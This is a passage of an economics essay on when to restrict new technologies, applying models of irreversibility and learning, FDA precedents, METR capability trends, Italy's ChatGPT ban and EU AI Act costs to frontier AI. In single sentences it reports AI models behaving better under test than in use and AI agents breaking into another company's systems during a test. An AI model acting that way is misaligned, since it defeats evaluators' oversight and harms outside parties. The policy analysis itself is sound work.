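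In Arrow and Fisher's case, only development is irreversible, since preserved land can still be developed later. But delay often causes permanent losses too. A patient who dies before a drug arrives gets no benefit from its later approval. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A regulator who calls a harm irreversible therefore also has to say what would be permanently lost by preventing it.

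A temporary restriction can also become permanent, as it did for GM crops in many countries. If a delay has an even chance of becoming a lasting ban, the 11*B* threshold rises to 15.5*B*. Wesseler and Zilberman used similar reasoning in reverse for Golden Rice.

In climate policy, "waiting" usually means postponing a rule while emissions continue. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares cutting emissions now with waiting for better evidence on how strongly the climate responds. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early cuts are better if scientists learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. The same theory can therefore support an early rule or a late one, depending on whether the rule or the technology is harder to reverse.

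### Slower adoption of a faster technology

The two-period example treats release as all or nothing, but a technology can spread one industry at a time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a faster-improving new one, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". Some of the industries using it would then be unable to switch back.

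The two economists assume that the damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities and outweighs its benefits. They also assume that if a disaster is coming, its chance of arriving each year doesn't depend on how many industries have adopted the technology. Waiting is therefore enough to learn about the risk, because each year without a disaster makes one look less likely.

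An industry should switch when

*gain this year > μ × λ × η × C*

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will prove disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would strike, and η is the chance that the industry would be stuck. *C* is the discounted cost of being stuck, summed over all future years. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more industries meet the condition. The industries that would do the least damage adopt the technology first. Adoption is gradual because this gives society some of the benefit while exposing fewer industries if the technology proves disastrous.

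Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) illustrated this in an earlier working paper. They assumed a 20 per cent chance that a new technology would lead to disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it struck, and damage of one to five times an industry's output. Half the industries using the technology would be stuck with it. They also assumed that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and that the new one starts out no better. If no disaster has happened after 20 years, the estimated chance of one falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to 3 per cent.

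| | New technology improves 2.6 per cent a year | New technology improves 3.8 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| First industry adopts | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Every industry has adopted | About 40 years | Almost 60 years |

The dates in the first row follow from their formula. The faster technology should start earlier, because it soon becomes much better than the old one, but it should take longer to spread everywhere.

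The reason is that a year's delay loses relatively little of a technology's value, while the damage from being stuck keeps growing along with the technology. At the model's discount rate of 4 per cent, one year's output from the slower technology is about 1.4 per cent of the value of all its future output. The share is 0.2 per cent for the faster technology, because so much of its value lies far ahead.

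This result depends heavily on the gap between the growth rate and the discount rate. A growth rate of 3.8 per cent is close to the 4 per cent discount rate, and if growth reached 4 per cent, the model's future benefits would become infinite and optimal adoption would fall to zero. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same formula has the faster technology reaching every industry in about 32 years and the slower one in about 36, which reverses the order. Faster progress therefore justifies slower adoption only under some assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

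The working paper's case for some regulation is stronger. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and high-risk industries may adopt it before low-risk ones. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that seriously harms a democracy. A uniform tax on the technology would slow everyone down but couldn't correct the order. The paper shows that a regulator can always improve on no regulation by leaving low-risk industries free to adopt and barring high-risk ones from adopting until a set date.

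### When only use can teach

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines what happens if people can learn only from real use. In its two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt the technology in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of the economy using it, so adoption by a fifth of the economy would give a 20% chance of discovering the harm.

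If the planner can withdraw the technology, the best choice is either full adoption or none, because a larger release is also a better experiment. With a 10 per cent chance of harm and no discounting, as in the worked example, full adoption is best as long as the harm would be no more than 19*B* a period. If the planner considered only the first period, the limit would be 10*B*. So the planner should sometimes accept an expected loss at first to learn more.

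If adoption is permanent, full adoption is best only up to 5.5*B* a period. At 10*B* the planner should start with half the economy, and above about 12*B* with none of it. (These figures come directly from the payoffs in Gans's model, because some general formulas in the 2024 manuscript contain slips.) Being able to learn makes a planner who expected the technology to be worthwhile adopt it more slowly, and may lead one who expected it to do more harm than good to try some of it.

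Gans thinks laboratory tests work well where they resemble real use, as with medicines and building materials. They work less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. Even for medicines, trials can miss a danger, as they did with Vioxx.

But using a product doesn't always reveal its harms quickly either. Good evidence of Facebook's harm to students took 18 years to appear, and asbestos diseases took decades. Both Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's treat the absence of bad news as good news, which would have been badly misleading for asbestos. If a harm stays hidden through both periods of the worked example, nobody withdraws the product in time, and the highest harm per period at which release is still justified falls from 19*B* to 10*B*.

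A limited release is an obvious compromise between full release and waiting. In a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans prefers small experiments to a pause in AI development. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles build their model around such trials in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator decides between wider release and withdrawal. They argue that a tax on expected harm would work less well because developers tend to be more optimistic than everyone else, and the regulator can't see how optimistic each one is.

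They report that many people once found it implausible that companies would limit a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos model for this purpose, under a programme called Project Glasswing. A limited release works best as a test when the harm would show up among a few users. It would be a poor test of harms like Facebook's, because students can compare themselves with classmates online only once most of the class has joined.

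### An industry that gains political power

Gans treats a technology as either reversible or irreversible from the start. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that a technology becomes less reversible as its industry grows. If a regulator has to let people use the technology to learn about it, companies meanwhile gain the means to resist regulation, and they may be able to block the best rule by the time the regulator knows what it is.

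Callander, a political economist at Stanford, says an industry's influence depends on the votes it can deliver through its workers and suppliers, the public's sympathy, its money and the places where its supporters live. He cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. The first companies in an industry can also lobby for technical standards that suit their own products, which pushes later companies to copy them and leaves other designs untried.

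He gives no formal model or data, but the worked example can show how much his argument might matter. Suppose the danger can be discovered only through use, and the regulator has a 50% chance of still being able to withdraw the product by then. The highest harm per period at which release is justified then falls from 19*B* to 13*B*.

The histories of asbestos and leaded petrol fit Callander's account. Europe's data protection law fits it less well, because the EU passed it when Google and Facebook were already enormous. Callander also considers only the industry's growing power, but delay can strengthen the industry's opponents, as it did with GM crops. He expects the industry to become hard to control, but if a government restricts a technology while learning about it, the restriction may be just as hard to remove.

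He suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong, while warning that the industry could capture the agency. He also suggests keeping the richest companies separate from those with many workers and public sympathy, so that no company has all these sources of influence. Either measure would let the technology spread while still allowing a later correction.

A technology can become entrenched without any lobbying. American power companies adopted light-water nuclear reactors after the Navy developed them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first and were probably safer. Collingridge's answer was to keep several designs available. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that it is sometimes better to put more research into the leading design, until its benefits exceed even the harm it might turn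 out to do. In his model, making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than an early ban. As with medical devices, this depends on whether victims can trace the harm to a company that can pay.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

Companies often know more than regulators about the dangers of their products. According to Callander, his earlier work with Li shows that regulators have trouble getting this information out of companies that hope to profit, and that competition makes it harder. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for a rule that works tolerably well whatever a company has learned, judging each rule by its worst possible result.

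They worry most about what they call "weak optimism". Suppose that the next expansion of a technology would bring a benefit of 10 and, if the technology is dangerous, do harm of 100, of which the company would bear 20. The company would go ahead if it put the chance of danger below 50 per cent, but expansion would be worthwhile for society only if the chance were below 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, the company would expand despite an expected loss to society. Each stretch without an accident can make the company just confident enough to continue, and in some versions of the model the resulting losses have no upper limit. A steady tax on expansion doesn't solve the problem.

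In their solution, the company pays a fixed fee and can then develop the technology freely up to a hard limit. Because the fee doesn't rise as the company expands, it gives the company no reason to stop below the limit, so the company will stop there only if it learns something bad. The company is keener on the technology than society is, so if it decides to stop, society should want it to stop too. At the limit, the company has to stop, however confident it is. If the regulator is also learning, the limit should change, but only when the regulator's beliefs do.

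Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend this to the case where people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. The best rule then limits how far the technology can grow in each period, and the regulator adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. Among the rules with the best guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. Callander's objection still applies, because a regulator may want to keep the limit but lack the power to do so.

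The mathematics doesn't determine where to put the limit or who should decide. Regulators would also need to measure the technology's scale, for example by the computing power used to train an AI model. Judging rules by their worst result gives great weight to disasters that may be very unlikely, although in the mathematical model the regulator can raise the limit as confidence grows.

Koh and Sanguanmoo are not calling for a limit now. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI models. In June 2026 the two economists wrote that the letter was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from them. But a technology with a 10 per cent chance of disaster will turn out harmless nine times in ten, so a good result can't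 show that the risk was worth taking.

Time can make a technology safer as well as better understood. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their rule can allow for this. In models of AI development by Nick Bostrom and by Gan (2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*), the gain in safety is the main reason to slow down.

### Which assumptions favour early restriction

The table compares each assumption with its absence, holding everything else the same.

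| Assumption | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or time will reveal the harm | Restricting first | The regulator can learn without exposing anyone |
| Only wide use will reveal the harm | Releasing first, unless the feared harm justifies a ban | Waiting loses benefits and teaches nothing |
| A small trial will reveal the harm | Limited release | Fewer people face the danger while the regulator learns |
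| The harm stops when the product is withdrawn | Releasing first | The regulator can correct a mistake |
| The harm stays hidden for decades | Restricting first | Withdrawal would come too late |
| Delay may turn into a permanent ban | Releasing first | A mistaken restriction would also be hard to correct |
| The industry gains power as it grows | Restricting first, or setting up a regulator early | Later rules may be impossible to pass |
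| Damage grows with the technology's capabilities | Gradual adoption | Being stuck with the technology becomes more costly |
| Companies know more than the regulator but bear less of the harm | A limit that rises with the regulator's confidence | Companies will continue at risks that society would refuse |
| Research will make the technology safer in the meantime | Restricting first | Delay reduces the danger itself |

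## How far the evidence carries over to frontier AI

People who want precautionary regulation of frontier AI often have the FDA in mind. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who did early work on the neural networks behind today's models, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). The measured costs of drug approval are a fair guide to the costs of such a system only if AI resembles a medicine in the ways that make approval work.

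Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that premarket approval works for medicines because regulators can identify the product and the companies, measure the risks, and see both the testing and the development. By late 2026 frontier AI met some of these conditions fairly well, but it did not meet the most important one, that regulators can measure the risks.

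### The product and the companies

Every patient who takes an approved drug gets the same molecule, but an AI model is much easier to alter. Its developer or a customer can train it further or connect it to other software, and either change can give it abilities that nobody tested. The regulator then has to decide whether the altered model is a new product, and evidence about one version may not apply to another.

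Governments have often used the computing power spent on training to decide which AI models their rules cover. The US executive order of 2023 set its threshold so high that it covered no model then in use, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives training computing power as an example of a measure that went wrong, and instead counts as frontier any model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition adjusts as the technology improves, but it misses models that score poorly overall and are dangerous in one field. In November 2026 *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) still found no agreed definition of frontier AI.

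The FDA already regulates medical devices that contain AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this works because most of them use fixed algorithms, which reviewers can examine. If an algorithm will change, the maker can agree with the FDA in advance which changes are acceptable and which need a new review. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the general models they are built on, because nobody can list all the harms a general model might cause.

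The companies that train frontier models are easier to identify, because training costs so much that few can do it. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). But many other businesses adapt and deploy these models, and the AI Now Institute points out that even Walmart is an AI company on a broad definition.

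### What regulators can see

An American company has to register a new drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and the hospitals and statisticians involved see much of what happens in the trial. An AI company can test a model on its own computers and choose what to publish. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls the published study "heavily redacted". Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence, and praises OpenAI for publishing more. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety plans, but these don't show how their models performed in tests.

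Drug regulators don't see everything either. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Bank regulators come closer to seeing everything, but this takes a large staff. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

AI development is partly visible, because a large training run needs a data centre whose owner can notice it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before such a run, and perhaps eventually wait for its approval. The stage at which a regulator steps in matters more for AI than for drugs. A failed drug does no harm if it is never sold, but an AI model can be dangerous before a rule requiring approval for sale would apply. Thieves can copy an unreleased model,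 and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

A rule on internal use would need careful drafting. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds that requiring companies to evaluate a model before using it to build the next one is more practical than banning self-improving AI, which nobody has defined. But he asks who would set the criteria.

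### Tests that measure risk

Drug testers mostly know what to look for. They can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients and estimate how often the drug causes it. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI.

The usual substitute is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. They tend to look for dangers people have already imagined. Financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis had the same weakness, as they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

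Testers can measure what a model can do much better than how likely it is to cause a disaster, but even measuring what it can do is becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 tasks that would each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task, to provide a human comparison, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. A frontier developer can afford that, but good tests also need people to design them. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

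The AI Now Institute replies that drugs were just as poorly understood until regulation gave companies a reason to study them. The history supports this. From 1906 the US government could only remove bad drugs from sale, and it did not generally review drugs before sale until 1938, after pharmacology had advanced. Carpenter and Ezell therefore suggest that lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, could help create the missing conditions. They acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough.

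### Separate injuries or one shared failure

Suppose two products each have a million users. The first gives every user a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within a year. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single failure that year that kills all its users. Each causes 100 deaths a year on average. After a year, the first product will almost certainly have killed between 70 and 130 people, so a regulator can measure the danger. The second will almost certainly have killed nobody, so its record will look the same as that of a perfectly safe product.

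Nearly all the evidence from medicines concerns injuries that occur independently of one another. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI failures may be connected, because many products rely on the same model and share its defects. Failures can also spread between systems, as when a power cut disrupts the internet, which causes further power cuts. This makes a good safety record weaker evidence of safety, which favours earlier restriction.

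Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson disagree in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They see AI as many technologies, whose risks in policing, for example, have little in common with those in music, and they would leave each use to the agency that already knows the field. They are right about many everyday harms, such as those from a faulty hiring program. The evidence from drugs and devices applies fairly well to these harms, but it is a poor guide to a failure that reaches every user at once.

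### Recalling a model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once. Merck could not do that with the Vioxx already in people's cupboards. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

In the two-period example, where only use could reveal the danger, the maximum harm per period at which release was justified fell by nearly half if the product could not be withdrawn. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts but not weights it has published, so the example favours permitting hosted models and restricting the publication of weights.

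Both conclusions are uncertain. The AI Now Institute finds that even the FDA is much less effective once a product is in commercial use, and businesses that depend on a hosted model will resist its withdrawal. Switching a model off also can't undo a theft or an attack it has already helped with. On the other hand, Thierer and Chilson warn that a licensing agency would tend to favour today's leading companies and hold back open-source models.

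### Models that change during the review

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models would improve greatly during a review as long as the FDA's.

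| Length of review | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|
| 6 months (deadline for priority drugs) | 3 times |
| 14.2 months (average in 2002) | 15 times |
| 27 months (average from 1967) | 180 times |

METR's time horizon trend holds up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the task lengths themselves were less certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Since the best models now handle tasks well beyond 30 minutes, this affects comparisons with the past more than projections from today.

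It is less clear whether the trend describes ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Naam compares forecasts based on METR's trend with OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times the length OpenAI observed. If that ratio stayed constant, AI's performance on real work would be about 18 months behind the forecasts but improving just as fast. But Naam says the gap is growing, so progress on real work is also slower. Even if task lengths took twice as long to double as in METR's trend, they would grow about fourfold during a 14-month review.

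Progress could also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR also estimated that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change.

Both sides cite this speed in their arguments. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works early, when information is poor, but may be useless by the time the information is good. Thierer and Chilson reply that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them. Fast progress is a reason to give a regulator staff and powers early, but also to avoid writing detailed technical requirements into law, because they will soon be out of date.

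### What a delay would lose

The AI Now Institute's 2024 statement that clear evidence of AI's specific benefits was lacking is harder to maintain now. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* credits recent advances in frontier models with solving the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Sales don't measure what such a result is worth, so Hausman's method for mobile phones would miss much of the benefit.

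The size of the loss also depends on what people use while they wait. Suppose today's models are worth $100 billion a year to their users and the next generation would add $20 billion. A six-month review of the new models would cost users $10 billion, because they could keep using the old ones. Counting the whole value of AI would overstate the loss at $60 billion. A patient with no other treatment loses far more when a drug is delayed.

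Large benefits still favour permission, and the $10 billion figure is too low if the review also delays later models. Developers use each generation of models to help build the next, so a rule that stopped them from using a model this way during its review could delay every later gain. A rule that delayed only the public release would do less damage.

### Rivals abroad

British patients who took a drug that the FDA had kept out of the US put no Americans at risk, but a dangerous AI model can harm people in a country that banned it, for instance through a cyberattack. If two countries each create half of the danger and one stops, it removes at most half of the risk to its own people, and less if its developers move to the other country, as Thierer and Chilson expect some would.

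This weakens the case for restriction by one country and strengthens the case for acting jointly. Carpenter and Ezell think common rules matter far more for AI than for medicines. They also give a reason to doubt that strict countries always lose out. European drug regulation was long looser than American, but it moved towards the American standard. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because a foreign AI model can do harm in a country without first getting permission to enter its market.

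### Two inferences from the same evidence

The case for regulating AI permissively starts from the measured losses caused by past restrictions. Bans on GM versions of just four crops cost an estimated $69 billion in a single year, and the 1962 drug law raised the cost of every new medicine. A general-purpose technology is useful in farming, medicine and almost every other industry, so a mistaken restriction on it would cause losses in all of them at once. It would also slow the research that produces new drugs and seeds, and few of the people who lost out would know it. Thierer and Chilson therefore argue that licensing would lead to "technological stagnation".

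Precautionary writers can accept that a general-purpose model multiplies the effects of a regulatory mistake, but they answer that it also multiplies harm, since a defect in the model can reach every industry that relies on it. Many of the historical losses attributed to regulation also involve technologies already known to have succeeded.

The precautionary inference rests on the harms in those studies having been recoverable. Vioxx may have cancelled a decade of gains from faster drug approval, but most patients survived, Merck withdrew the drug, and later medicines could make up some of the loss. A mistake that ended human life would leave nobody to correct it, so averages from recoverable harms can't measure that loss. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues from the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone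 action against a serious and irreversible harm, and concludes that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

Those who favor a permissive approach reply that anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and a rule that responded to every imagined one would forbid almost everything. Carpenter and Ezell, who take neither side, also warn against adopting the strictest response merely because an exercise produced a horrific result. An analysis has to account for the efforts people would make to limit the damage.

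Suppose a year's delay to frontier AI would cost $1 trillion. HHS values one life at $14.1 million, which puts eight billion deaths at about $113,000 trillion, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 113,000. That value is meant for small individual risks and is dubious here. But even a value 100 times lower would justify the delay if it cut the chance by 1 in 1,000, and no value would justify it if it didn't cut the chance at all. The disagreement is therefore about how much a delay would reduce the chance of extinction, which we can't estimate from studies of drugs, crops and websites.

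### What transfers from each case

| Case | What carries over to frontier AI | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval after 1962 | Expensive proof reduces the number of new products and favours large companies | The size of the loss, and trials that can count a known harm |
| Faster drug approval and Vioxx | A slow response to evidence after release can do more harm than a fast review | Deaths of separate patients as a guide to one shared failure |
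| Medical devices | Published requirements shorten the wait for the first maker of a new product | The good safety record under looser rules, which covered familiar devices and relied on lawsuits |
| GM crops | A temporary restriction can last for decades and spread through trade | The $69 billion, and the reassurance from years of growing much the same plants |
| Voice mail and mobile phones | Delay can cost consumers billions without their noticing | Estimates for services chosen because they succeeded |
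| Internet services | Rules can deter products that nobody has yet seen, and harm can take years to prove | Commercial success as evidence that a dangerous capability is safe |
| Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs | Waiting is costly when harm is slow to appear, especially if industry controls the evidence | Damage that persists for decades after withdrawal, except where developers publish weights or the harm is itself permanent |
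| Nuclear closures | The effect of a restriction depends on what people use instead | The death rate from coal, which has no known equivalent for AI |

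## What AI rules and their absence have cost so far

Governments have restricted AI products often enough to provide some direct evidence of the cost, but there is far less of it than for drugs or crops, and the most careful measurement covers four working days in Italy.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot. It said OpenAI had no legal basis under EU data protection law for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns, and Italians regained access in late April.

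Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, treated Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment. They used public records of code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones, who still had ChatGPT. They reported within three weeks of the ban that the Italians' output had fallen by about 50 per cent for two working days.

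That figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program) by people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On a typical day 2.4 per cent of them published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and neither did the work of programmers who listed no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that study with a larger one that added Spain to the comparison and followed more than 36,000 programmers. For four days before and four days after the ban, they recorded whether each person had done any productive work on the site.

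| Programmers | Average chance of productive work on a given day | Change after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1 per cent | +0.6 points (not significant) |
| Less experienced (joined in 2017 or later) | 23.4 per cent | +1.9 points (weakly significant) |
| Experienced | 22.9 per cent | −0.8 points (not significant) |

The margin of error for all programmers runs from a fall of about 4 per cent to a rise of about 9 per cent, so a 50 per cent drop can't be true of Italian programmers in general. Less experienced programmers may have done better without ChatGPT, since project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that the 2023 chatbot was often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to programming questions were incorrect, and users missed the errors 39 per cent of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted the less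 experienced programmers.

The ban did reduce the chance that a programmer closed an "issue", such as a bug report, by about a third. Google searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. GitHub's own AI coding assistant stayed available throughout. The study therefore measures the loss of one product that people could replace or still access by other means. Kreitmeir and Raschky still warn governments about the economic cost of sudden bans, a warning that goes somewhat further than their main result supports.

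The study is well designed, but four days is too short to show what a lasting ban would do. Current models are also far more useful to programmers than the ChatGPT of 2023. The study doesn't estimate the value of the privacy that the ban was meant to protect.

### Late launches

Europeans have also had to wait for AI products that no regulator had formally banned. Google opened its Bard chatbot to more than 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Apple released its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024, and European iPhone owners got them about five months later. Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.

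The EU's AI Act caused neither delay. Bard arrived a year before the Act became law, and Apple blamed its delay on a different law. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulators for a late launch. Users probably lost little from either delay, because they could use ChatGPT in the meantime.

### What the AI Act was expected to cost

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess students. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. The best-known cost estimates were made before legislators settled the text.

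Mueller wrote *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021) for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. Besides the cost in the title, he predicted that the law would cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent. He took his data from a study for the European Commission. CEPS, one of the organisations behind that study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that he had applied the study's 17 per cent compliance cost to all AI investment. According to CEPS, the figure was a share of spending on a high-risk system, and only for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements.

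Mueller's total depends heavily on these assumptions. He counted about 35 per cent of the economy as high-risk sectors, while CEPS used a high-risk share of 10 per cent and the Commission expected between 5 and 15 per cent. Scaling his total to either of those shares would lower it substantially.

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Five-year cost if companies meet no requirements already | Five-year cost if they already meet half |
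|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | €1.6 billion | €0.8 billion |
| 10 per cent | €3.1 billion | €1.6 billion |
| 15 per cent | €4.7 billion | €2.3 billion |
| 35 per cent | €10.9 billion | €5.4 billion |
| 100 per cent (Mueller's total) | €31 billion | €15.5 billion |

Mueller's 35 per cent is too high for this purpose, because the Act covers only particular uses within a sector. He seems to have accepted that the share was crucial, since he says in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate depends on what fraction of systems the law will treat as high-risk.

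The burden on a small company could still be heavy. Makers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking their own work. CEPS put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Commission staff left this out of their estimate because they thought most companies making AI already had one. That is less likely to be true of a start-up than of a medical device maker. The German AI Association later estimated a cost of €300,000 a year for certification and staff, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

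The direct costs of complying with the EU AI Act look trivial for frontier developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) budgeted for outside evaluators, paperwork and five extra staff working for several months on each model. For a model the size of GPT-4, it estimated a total of about €1 million, or 0.22 per cent of an investment of €457 million. The share was 1.34 per cent for the smallest models in the analysis and 0.07 per cent for the largest, so these rules, like the 1962 drug law, are less of a burden for big companies.

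The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it based its estimate on a European Parliament draft that differs from the final law. The estimate allowed at most about €410,000 for outside evaluation, which now looks low given the cost of testing current models on long tasks. It also left out the cost of delay. If the rules delayed a €2 billion model by one month, and the developer's cost of capital were 8 per cent a year, the delay would cost about €13 million, not counting lost sales. That is roughly nine times the estimated compliance cost for a model of that size.

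### The postponed rules

The cost estimates for the high-risk rules can't yet be compared with actual costs, because the EU has postponed those rules. The delay, set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main high-risk rules would have applied six days later.

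| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems used on their own | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

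The main reason was that the EU had written requirements before finishing the technical standards that explain how to meet them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission asked two standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE said in *AI omnibus* (2026) that without standards, guidance and working authorities, "compliance is not realistically possible". Legislators largely agreed, and acknowledged in the regulation that the delays made the burden heavier than expected.

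Ariel Stern found a similar problem with medical devices, where approval times fell once the FDA published what evidence it wanted. The EU could therefore have avoided some of the AI Act's cost by preparing better, without weakening the requirements. The same problem could recur. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission proposed starting the rules six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards were ready. The member states and the Parliament chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will take effect even if the standards aren't ready.

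Postponement also leaves the people the rules are meant to protect with less protection. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the new deadline can generally stay on sale without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The extra sixteen months therefore let more products escape the rules, some of them for years. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She complains that the EU has only delayed the requirements and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

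The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that its proposals would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers a whole package of digital laws, so it can't be used to estimate the AI Act's cost.

### Why Europe's investment gap proves little

Critics often point out that Europe invests far less in AI than the United States. The gap is much older than the AI Act, as the venture capital figures for cloud computing showed. To show that the Act widened the gap, one would need to know what investment would have been without it, and the usual statistics are badly suited to that.

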